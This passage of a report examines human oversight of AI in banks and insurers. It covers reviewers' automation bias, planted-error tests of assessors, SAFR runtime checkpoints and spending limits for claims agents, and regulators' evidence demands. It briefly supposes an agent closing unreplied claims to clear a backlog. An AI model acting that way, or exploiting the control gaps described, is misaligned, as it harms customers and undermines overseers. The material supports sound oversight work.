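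The doctors therefore caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, which is closer to the inattentive claims team's rate than to the attentive team's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that they missed omissions about as often as false statements. Doctors are better trained in medicine than most bank employees are in lending. More than one in five drafts were faulty, so rarity is unlikely to explain the misses.

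Human review of machine-written text can work much better than this. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that the doctor reviewing the notes was in the room and remembers what the patient said. Speech-recognition errors also tend to be visible nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. Similarly, an assessor who interviewed the policyholder should be better at checking a summary of the interview than a colleague who has only the summary.

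Researchers have not clearly established that fluency itself causes people to miss errors. Sánchez considers it plausible, because confident language can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would have to put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one, which a bank could do cheaply with old loan files.

### Seeing only what the model selects

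Many firms plan to have people review only the difficult cases. BCG's *Why AI Demands a New Insurance Talent Model* (2026) predicts that an underwriter who now reads 200 straightforward submissions a month will instead concentrate on 10 or 15 unusual ones. This would save a lot of time, but the model will often determine which cases are treated as unusual.

Suppose the claims model refers the 100 claims it rates as least certain, and these include 20 of the day's 50 errors. Even perfect assessors would miss the 30 errors in the claims they never saw. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they correct 12 and leave 38. Extra training or time could help them correct at most eight more. If the model misreads a flood clause but rates its reading as completely certain, it won't refer the affected claims, so the assessors could conclude that the system handles floods well.

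This can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to alert staff to patients with a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge how the system performed across all patients. The hospitals needed someone to examine patients for whom no alert had sounded, so better doctors would not have solved the problem. An insurer likewise has to sample the claims its model did not refer for review.

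### How far the results apply to banks and insurers

Most of these experiments probably overstate how often bank staff would follow bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that looked for automation bias, of which nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and were paid to work fast. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. The experiments also planted far more errors than a firm would tolerate in a live system, such as three wrong recommendations out of six.

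Some professionals do resist bad advice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, and found that experts' decisions hardly changed when an algorithm's predictions varied for arbitrary reasons. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), an experiment with a large European savings bank, reports that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not make the advice worse.

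Research on lending points to unnecessary overrides as much as to blind acceptance. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value on complicated cases, and when they asked applicants for hard facts that the AI had already processed. The researchers interpret both as signs that officers distrusted the AI. Officers helped most when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would support the business. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' average performance, but background information about the patient did.

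In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Sánchez reports a trial with 50 physicians in which those who had GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently couldn't tell when to take its advice. Newer models are much stronger, so overruling them is more likely to be a mistake.

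There is least evidence on the task that matters most here, checking credit assessments or claims summaries written by a language model. The lending studies mostly used predictive models that gave a score or a recommendation, and the studies of written text come from medicine. A trial registered by Su et al. (2025) as *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* should help. It gives randomly selected loan officers at a bank an assistant built from general AI models and the bank's own lending data, and was due to run until the end of September 2026.

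### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. In two experiments that Agudo and colleagues published in 2024, participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after.

But judging first doesn't solve the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then changed their minds about whether the share was above a key threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Judging first also uses up most of the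 time the AI's draft saves, so a bank might do it only for its largest loans or for a random sample.

Another approach is to show reviewers the reasons for a recommendation, but the results are mixed. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the findings: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out. A link to the payslip behind an income figure meets that condition, unlike a paragraph on why the applicant seems reliable.

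Explanations have helped people check algorithms in lending. In an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They didn't override it much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to override, because they could spot factors that contradicted each other. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more risky loans. Decisions were worse among evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often. *1 + 1 > 2?*, an earlier experiment by Lu and Zhang at a large Asian microloan company, found that evaluators did best when they had both explanations and plenty of information about the applicant.

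Simplifying the advice can also help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors review simplified versions of real applications. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. However, these participants knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so following it more closely was bound to improve their accuracy. The method would not help an officer find an income figure that the AI had misread.

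*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong answer might make a reviewer even less careful.

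Flagging uncertain predictions for closer review can do harm if the reviewer is biased. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system does this. If a prediction favours approving an applicant from a minority group but is uncertain, a prejudiced officer can use the flag as a reason to refuse. A bank that uses such flags should compare overrides across different groups of applicants.

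Planted errors may keep reviewers alert as well as give auditors evidence. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The practice seems to have made people readier to report a target, so it probably also produced more false alarms. An insurer could try this by starting each shift with ten old claims, four of them containing errors, and showing assessors their results immediately.

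Less evidence supports making reviewers write down their reasons. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more value when their notes contained more information that an AI can't easily collect. But the lender required every officer to give reasons, so the comparison can't show what effect the requirement had. Officers who had learned something useful would also have had more to write.

Rotation has only indirect support, from the findings on fatigue, and no trial appears to have measured its effect on people who check loans or claims. A bank could test it by having half of its officers write one in ten assessments from the original documents, without a draft, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. If a full assessment takes two hours and a review takes half an hour, an officer who handles 40 files a month would spend an extra six hours a month.

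## Oversight of agents that act on their own

Most remedies for careless review depend on a person seeing the AI's work before it takes effect. When an AI agent pays a claim by itself, nobody checks the decision first, so much of the oversight has to come from limits set in advance on what the agent may do.

### What changes when the system acts

An agent may take a dozen actions to settle one claim, such as opening the policy, requesting weather records, writing to the customer and instructing the bank. At 1,000 claims a day, a person who spent ten seconds approving each of the 12,000 actions would need more than 33 hours, and ten seconds is too little time for a proper review. The insurer therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

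Some of an agent's actions are hard to undo. An insurer may never recover an overpayment, and it can't take back a customer's medical records that an agent has emailed to the wrong address.

Errors also pass from step to step. If an agent misreads the date of a storm, it may check the weather for the wrong day, conclude that the policy doesn't cover the damage and write to tell the customer. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task is free of errors only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Real agents may do better if later steps catch earlier mistakes. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) warns that small errors can cascade into serious harm when agents act at machine speed, though IBM has an interest in the warning because it sells services in this field.

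*AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) argues that an agent may take an unexpected action to reach its assigned goal, and that staff may struggle to spot the problem before it compounds. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of claims might close any claim where the customer hasn't replied within a day.

### How SAFR checks an action

The most detailed proposal for controlling agents in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published on 3 July 2026 by Singapore's MAS and a group of financial and technology firms. "Runtime" means while a system is operating. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the eight industry members that helped write the white paper. Boksic's employer sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, so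 the article is partly an advertisement, but it quotes the white paper at length.

SAFR would put a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, to address a gap in existing controls. Firms assess a model before launch and audit it afterwards, but nobody checks an action at the moment the agent takes it. When an agent does refer something to a person today, the referral is often just an email alert or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors.

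Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's four components. Suppose the storm claims agent is about to pay $900 for a broken fence.

The agent first declares the payment in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope also lists the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. The *agent identity* component then confirms that the request comes from an agent on the insurer's register. This confirmation could be difficult for some Australian firms, since APRA found they had not adapted their access controls to non-human users.

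Next, the checkpoint compares the payment with the *controls repository*, the firm's rulebook. Its rules, which come from company policy, regulation, product terms and any customer instructions, together determine what the agent is authorised to do. Some checks have a definite answer, such as whether $900 is within the agent's limit, while others require an estimate, such as whether the photographs are good enough evidence of storm damage.

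The *disposition engine* then chooses one of four outcomes. For the claims agent, they might work like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The checkpoint blocks the action | A payment on a policy that lapsed before the storm |
| Escalate | A person decides | A $6,000 claim for a damaged roof |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | $300 for spoiled food after a confirmed power cut |
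| Observe | The action goes ahead, flagged for monitoring | $900 for a fence in a street with unusually many fence claims |

The choice depends on how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it looks. Boksic points out that a firm can't recognise an unusual action unless it knows what normal activity looks like. A new agent has no such history, which is a good reason to send more of its early cases to people.

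"Deny" applies to the agent's action, not the customer's claim. But if the checkpoint blocks a payment and nobody follows up, a machine has in effect refused the claim. An insurer would be wise to send blocked payments to an assessor unless the reason is trivial, such as a duplicate.

Finally, the *audit log* records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The firm can add entries but can't alter old ones without leaving traces. SAFR also requires the log to be independent of anyone with an interest in how events are described later, so an agent's own account of its work isn't enough.

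According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can implement the checkpoint by building agents that produce the envelope themselves, or by installing a gateway that intercepts the instructions existing agents send to other systems. The gateway would probably suit agents bought from a supplier, but it may reveal less about an agent's reasons.

### Uses and legal status

SAFR is meant for agents that act, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit applications, filing regulatory reports or settling insurance claims. The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments, and in client engagement, they draft material within approved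 limits. These last two uses are closer to drafting than to acting, so they are weaker tests of a checkpoint designed to stop harmful actions. The published accounts give no figures for how many bad actions the checkpoint stopped or how many good ones it delayed.

SAFR is not supervisory guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026) stresses that it neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. A bank can ignore it without breaching any requirement, although MAS's separate Guidelines on AI risk do apply to agents. *Singapore*, by another law firm, Charltons Quantum, is more cautious. It notes that earlier voluntary work, such as the FEAT principles, came to frame MAS's conversations with firms, and it advises firms to assume that inspectors will eventually ask about SAFR. The history supports this prediction, but MAS has not confirmed it.

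SAFR builds on a toolkit that Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, published with MAS in March 2026. The toolkit's handbook gives detailed advice on setting up AI risk management. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that the handbook covers agents as well as traditional and generative AI, so a firm can manage them all within the same framework. Charltons Quantum argues that MindForge classified the risks but did not specify what would stop an agent when it attempts a forbidden action, which is the question SAFR addresses.

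### Setting limits for the claims agent

Suppose an insurer gives its storm claims agent three escalation thresholds. The agent may pay a claim if the claim is for $2,000 or less, the agent is at least 90% confident in its decision, and its payments for the day have not yet reached $500,000. All other claims go to an assessor.

On an ordinary day, the insurer receives 1,000 claims. Of these, 300 exceed $2,000 and another 100 fall below the agent's confidence threshold, so 400 go to human assessors. If each assessor can decide 20 claims a day, the insurer needs 20 assessors. The agent pays the other 600 claims, which average $800 each, for a total of $480,000.

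After a big storm, 3,000 claims arrive in one day in the same proportions. The agent could pay 1,800 of them under the first two limits, but it reaches the daily total after 625. The other 1,175 go to the 20 assessors, along with the 1,200 that would have gone to them anyway. The assessors then have 2,375 claims, which is almost six days' work.

The table shows how many claims would go to people if the insurer changed one limit at a time. It assumes that 500 of the ordinary day's claims are for $1,000 or less and that the agent is confident enough to pay 430 of these, at an average of $550. It also assumes that a 95% confidence limit would raise the number of uncertain claims from 100 to 220 without changing the average payment.

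| Limits | Ordinary day (1,000 claims) | Storm day (3,000 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 400 | 2,375 |
| Payment limit cut to $1,000 | 570 | 2,091 |
| Confidence limit raised to 95% | 520 | 2,375 |
| Daily total raised to $1.5 million | 400 | 1,200 |

Cutting the payment limit gives assessors more work on an ordinary day but less on the storm day, because smaller payments use up the daily total more slowly. Raising the confidence limit doesn't change their workload on the storm day, because the agent still reaches the daily total after 625 payments. An insurer that tested its limits only on ordinary days would miss both effects.

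The daily total also affects who waits for payment. If the agent pays claims in the order they arrive, people who file in the morning get paid before those without power or internet. The insurer could instead reserve part of the total for urgent needs such as temporary accommodation.

The payment limit caps the loss on one claim, and the daily total caps the day's loss at $500,000 even if every payment is wrong. Both mainly protect the insurer, since an agent can underpay customers without reaching either limit. The insurer also needs limits on deductions and delays to protect customers.

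The confidence limit is the least reliable, because an agent's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. The insurer can test this on old claims. If the agent was right on only 80% of the claims where it reported 90% confidence, the limit is too low. Even if its stated confidence were accurate, an agent that was exactly 90% confident in all 600 payments would get about 60 wrong.

### Who may change the limits

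On the storm day, the head of claims will be under pressure to raise the daily total. Raising it would halve the assessors' queue and get money to people with damaged homes. It would also triple the amount the agent could lose in a day, just when the claims are least like those the insurer tested it on.

A sensible arrangement is for the claims department to propose the limits, the risk function to check them against test results, and an accountable executive to approve them within the risk appetite the board has set. Any assessor on duty should be able to lower a limit or pause the agent, since a mistaken pause only causes delay. Two people, one of them from outside the claims department, should have to approve any increase, and it should expire after a day or two unless they renew it. On the storm day, they might have assessors check 150 of the morning's payments, then raise the total limit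 to $1 million if few are wrong.

APRA and ASIC's roundtable participants wanted a similar arrangement for cyber incidents, with boards deciding before a crisis who has authority. The arrangement also gives the executive something specific to answer for, because a decision to raise the total to $1.5 million at 3 pm on a named person's authority is much easier to examine later than a general duty to oversee the agent.

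The firm also has to enforce the limit outside the agent. A language model may misinterpret an instruction not to pay more than $2,000, but a payment system can reject larger amounts regardless of how the model understood the instruction. SAFR enforces limits this way, with a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. This makes the rulebook sensitive, so the developers who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to edit the rulebook on their own.

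### Project Nemo

In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched a system of agents in Australia, called Project Nemo, for claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents:

- a planner, which starts and coordinates the work
- a cyber agent, which protects the data
- a coverage agent, which checks whether the policy covers spoiled food
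- a weather agent, which confirms that a matching weather event took place
- a fraud agent, which looks for signs of fraud
- a payout agent, which works out the amount
- an audit agent, which reviews the process and writes a summary for a claims professional.

The professional then decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes in total. Such claims used to take four days or more because staff gave priority to serious damage. They now take a day or a few hours, and Allianz puts the reduction at 80%. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for a person or for the payment to go through.

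These figures all come from the company, whose accounts differ in tone. In an April 2026 award announcement, Allianz Australia (2026) described Nemo as a pilot with the "potential" to reduce processing time, so the 80% figure is best read as a result from a limited trial.

According to Allianz, payout decisions are "never automated". The claims professional therefore makes the decision, but receives a summary that one agent wrote about the other agents' work. If the weather agent matched the claim to the wrong suburb, the summary could repeat the mistake. Allianz has not published how often its staff change the agents' recommendation, or how long they spend on each claim.

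This weakness is tolerable because the claim limit is low and the main facts, a power cut and a list of food, are easy to check. Even a careful review would be practical, since 5,000 claims at two minutes each would take about 167 hours, a little over a day's work for twenty people. Allianz is considering agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments. Property damage would be a much harder test, because the amounts are larger and a summary can leave out the detail that decides the claim.

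Allianz calls a human in the loop a core principle "across all our AI applications", but its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. People handle the cases the system is uncertain about, and customers can always reach a person. This looks like a reasonable way to pay simple vet bills, but nobody decides the automated claims individually, so the principle must mean something looser in Germany than it does in Nemo. Customers in Germany receive simple payments within a few hours, about as fast as Nemo's best cases. The products are too different for a firm comparison, but they give little reason to think that Nemo's human decision delays customers much.

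### Agents at banks

Banks have mostly started with back-office work. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes an agent at the American bank BNY that can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer at 2 am and pull the records. BNY and Singapore's DBS both use back-office agents but limit their autonomy. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents to review applications for government-backed small business loans for compliance, which cut the work from eight to ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). The time saved doesn't show whether the faster review still finds the problems that the slower one did, and it is valuable only if it does.

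Agents are also taking on more customer-facing work. In December 2026, executives at the Canadian bank BMO promoted the use of agents to service cards, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). A card agent that answers a question about a fee is low-risk, but one that can cancel a card or waive a debt needs limits like those on the claims agent.

Banks are stricter with their customers' agents. Within one week in October, four large American banks adopted the same rule, which lets outside agents see a customer's accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A bank can test and restrict its own agent, but it may know nothing about a customer's agent or its instructions.

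*Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, made a similar point in November. Chia advised consumers not to give agents their login details and asked who is responsible if an agent exceeds its instructions. A new phase of SAFR will develop a "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank would learn who an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. MAS also plans a controlled trial in which companies set their treasury agents' mandates and banks set the conditions for accepting each instruction. If an agent then pays the wrong supplier, the company and the bank might each argue that the other's limits should have prevented it. The trial may show how to divide responsibility in such cases, but Chia offered no rule for doing so.

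### Do limits set in advance count as human oversight?

Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS, compares using AI agents to hiring an outside investment manager. A rich family's investment office sets the manager's mandate and "does not approve every trade", as Tan reports, yet few people would say that the family has given up control of its money. Menon used the comparison to argue for strict limits on agents, but it also suggests that good limits can be a form of oversight.

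Limits have advantages over reviewing each case. The people who set them have time to think and can look at thousands of past claims at once. A limit applies to every claim, at any hour, and isn't subject to fatigue. Since reviewers in experiments often missed most of the planted errors, a well-tested limit may protect customers better than an assessor who approves hundreds of files a day. Charltons Quantum compares SAFR's checkpoint to the "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person approves each transaction, except that code provides the approval.

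But code can apply only the tests that somebody thought of. A second person may notice that a signature looks odd or that an elderly customer seems confused, even if no rule mentions either. The investment manager in Menon's comparison also exercises judgement within the mandate, and can call the family when the mandate no longer makes sense. With an agent, there may be nobody exercising judgement at that level.

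When the executive approved the $2,000 limit in March, they judged that the insurer could tolerate mistakes below that size. That is an important human decision, but it is about a class of claims, not about whether a particular roof leaked because of a storm in June. If the agent gets that policyholder's claim wrong, no person has considered it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the agent's decisions to pay claims within its limits would be solely automated, however carefully people had set those limits.

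Someone who sets limits is therefore acting as an accountable person or a monitor, not as a decision-maker. That is enough for small payments under any of the standards APRA has set out. Limits alone seem inadequate for high-risk decisions, where APRA expects human involvement, but they can be a good way to make sure those decisions reach a person. Their value then depends on whether high-risk decisions trigger them. A $1,500 claim for temporary accommodation falls below the agent's payment limit, yet a wrong refusal could leave a family sleeping in a car. An insurer that takes the customer impact factor in SAFR seriously would send every proposed refusal of such a claim to an assessor, whatever the amount.

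Reviewers also need to be able to judge the cases they receive. Singapore's national framework for agents, as summarised by LatticeFlow AI, recommends showing them the data considered, the main factors and the known uncertainties, so that they can "evaluate rather than defer". They still need the original documents.

The timing of human review matters as much as the information the reviewer has. Suppose an agent writes to a policyholder that the policy covers the roof, books a roofer, and then refers the $6,000 payment to an assessor because it exceeds the agent's limit. The assessor has full authority to refuse, but refusing would now break a promise, and the roofer may already have started work. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), Singapore's framework combines limits on an agent's powers with human approval at significant checkpoints. For the roof claim, that approval should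 come before the agent writes to the policyholder, even though the agent won't have spent any money by then.

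## How a firm can show that its oversight works

A firm can have a reviewer approve every important step an AI agent takes and still not know whether the reviewer catches errors. A supervisor who sees only the reviewer's signatures can't know either. The firm therefore needs evidence of how well both its reviewers and its AI perform.

US supervisors have started asking for evidence. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that they now raise AI in routine examinations. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) lists governance, suppliers and kill switches among the subjects. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

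### What each kind of record can prove

An *inventory* of AI uses shows that a firm knows what it has to oversee. In *Guideline E-23*, Canada's prudential supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects each entry to give the model's version, owner, reviewer and approver, its data sources, approved uses and known limitations, and the date of its last review. Because the inventory alone doesn't show what it omits, an examiner could compare it with the firm's software invoices.

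A firm can show what happened in each case if its *decision log* keeps the AI's original draft, the final decision, the model version and a list of the documents the reviewer opened. If a bank's system overwrites the draft when an officer edits it, nobody can calculate an override rate later. As with SAFR's records for agents, the people whose work the log covers shouldn't be able to alter it.

Review times are more reliable as evidence of a poor review than of a careful one. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but when a file stays open for 20 minutes, the officer may have been reading it carefully or may have been away from the desk. Averages can also hide rushed reviews, since an officer who spends 19 minutes on half her files and one minute on the rest averages ten minutes per file.

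*Complaints and reversals* reveal errors that everyone in the firm missed. They arrive late, and they mostly concern refusals, since few borrowers complain that a bank lent them too much. Suppose an insurer refuses 5,000 claims, 200 policyholders appeal, and the insurer reverses 80 of those refusals. At least 1.6% of the refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the insurer can't assume that 40% of the other refusals were wrong too. It could get a fair estimate by reopening a random sample of the 4,800 claims that nobody appealed.

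Tests before launch show how one version of a system performed on one set of files. They are more useful if reviewers take part, because the firm will rely on both the model and the reviewers. Continuous monitoring is meant to detect later changes. In the loan tool example, the supplier replaced the model in March. At 1,500 loans a month, a bank that tested only every January would have made about 15,000 loans with the new model before the next test.

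APRA criticised firms for relying on checks made at one point in time and expects monitoring to be "continuous and proportionate". But the consultancy Grant Thornton told Australian firms that APRA was not telling risk and audit staff they need continuous monitoring. Grant Thornton is right that APRA's letter created no new binding duty, but its reading is hard to reconcile with APRA's wording.

*Internal audit* checks whether the firm's other evidence is reliable. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), auditors judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They generally don't repeat the model tests themselves. An auditor might pick 20 approved loans from the log and ask to see the supporting documents, or test the reviewers without warning the lending department.

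### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose two insurers each review 1,000 AI drafts a day and change ten of them, so both report an override rate of 1%. At the first, the model gets ten drafts wrong, and the assessors correct nine of them and spoil one good draft. At the second, the model gets 100 wrong and the assessors correct ten. The first insurer's customers receive two wrong decisions a day, and the second's receive 90.

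If a share *e* of drafts is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those and change a share *f* of the good ones, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The override rate alone is not enough to work out all three shares. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes worries among bank leaders about inattentive staff who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

A high override rate is ambiguous too. OSFI gives "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model, which makes sense if the reviewers are right. But reviewers who distrust a sound model would also override it often.

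A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. After the March update in the loan example, 5% of the approved loans were based on drafts that left out a debt. If officers had been catching most of the new omissions, the override rate should have risen sharply that month. A rate that stayed at 1% would have been a warning that officers may not have been catching most of them.

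### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An insurer can measure *c* directly. Staff outside the claims department take 14 correct drafts, put one error into each, slip them into the normal queue and count how many the assessors correct. If the assessors miss an error, the outside staff withdraw it before it affects a customer.

Suppose the assessors catch all 14 errors. If their true detection rate were 80%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. Because this is under 5%, the insurer can rule out a detection rate below 80% at 95% confidence. A test with 13 errors would be too small, since 0.8¹³ is about 5.5%. The 95% means that a team that catches 80% or fewer would get a perfect score less than once in 20 attempts. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this team's detection rate is above 80%.

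One miss weakens the conclusion considerably. A team with an 80% detection rate has about a 20% chance of catching at least 13 of the 14 errors, so the insurer can no longer rule out that rate, only rates below about 70%. To allow for one miss and still rule out 80%, it has to plant more errors from the start.

| Detection rate to rule out | Errors needed if reviewers catch all | Errors needed if they miss one |
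|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 9 | 14 |
| Below 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Below 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 95% | 59 | 93 |

The insurer must decide in advance how many errors to plant. If it plants 14 and, after one miss, adds eight more to try to reach 21 out of 22, a team that catches 80% of errors would pass about 7% of the time, which is more than the test is supposed to allow. A miss doesn't show that the team is poor, because even assessors who catch 95% of errors would miss at least one of 14 about half the time.

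The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The planted errors are as varied and as hard to spot as the model's real ones. A claim for $90,000 of spoiled food would test very little.
- The assessors don't know which drafts contain them, or that a test is under way.
- The planted errors are rare enough not to change how people work, because reviewers find more errors when errors are common.
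- Each error is a separate trial. Fourteen copies of the same mistake in one assessor's queue come close to being a single trial.

The team's overall result can also hide one member's failure. If nine assessors in ten caught every planted error and the tenth never read the drafts, the team would catch 90% of the errors on average and have a 23% chance of a perfect score. An assessor who rejected every draft would also catch all the planted errors, so the insurer has to check whether the overrides were justified.

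The two figures are much more useful together than alone. If the override rate is 1% and assessors catch at least 80% of errors, no more than 1.25% of drafts can be wrong (0.01 ÷ 0.8). At most a fifth of those, or 2.5 in every 1,000 drafts, get through. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, this rules out the second insurer's situation, where 90 got through.

Sampling finished decisions has a similar statistical limit. If an insurer checks 300 at random and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, or ten wrong decisions a day. To find rare but serious errors, the insurer therefore needs a targeted search, such as a check of every refused claim above a certain amount.

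### Model risk management and effective challenge

Many of these methods come from model risk management, which banks use to check the models behind their lending, trading and capital calculations. Its best-known text is SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. SR 11-7's guiding principle was effective challenge, which it described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

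According to the OCC (2011), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose an analyst has to check a new credit-scoring model before launch. She has the wrong incentives if her bonus depends on launching on time. She lacks competence if she can't follow the statistics, and she lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore her report. The guidance also says that banks can reduce model risk but not eliminate it, so they should also limit how they use a model, monitor it and consider other information.

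On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. It keeps the principle of effective challenge but replaces incentives with independence as one of the conditions for it. It also describes three ways to check a model. *Conceptual soundness* concerns whether the design and assumptions make sense. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. *Ongoing monitoring* looks for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less reliable.

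The revision is less demanding than the original. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the changes as promoting greater flexibility.

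A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". These systems still need controls, which the footnote leaves each bank to choose through its own risk management and governance. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, with the odd result that it applies to an older credit-scoring model but not to a language model that reads the payslips and recommends a decision. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that the exclusion leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. The agencies announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision.

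In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The OCC calls these "Super Intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The framework suggests that banks base their controls on the harm a failure could cause rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's six pillars, "Assurance", covers evidence that controls still work, including testing, records and internal audit.

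Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no expectations for banks. According to the law firm, the framework describes a monitor as someone with both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A bank could demonstrate that ability with a drill that times how long the staff on duty at 2 am take to stop an AI agent. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. An examiner who found the same statement in a bank's file would have good reason to ask for more evidence of the review.

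It is unclear how hard American examiners will press. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. That should reduce unnecessary paperwork for banks. But evidence that reviewers are inattentive usually concerns process, and the resulting financial losses may not appear for years.

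### Canada's broader guideline

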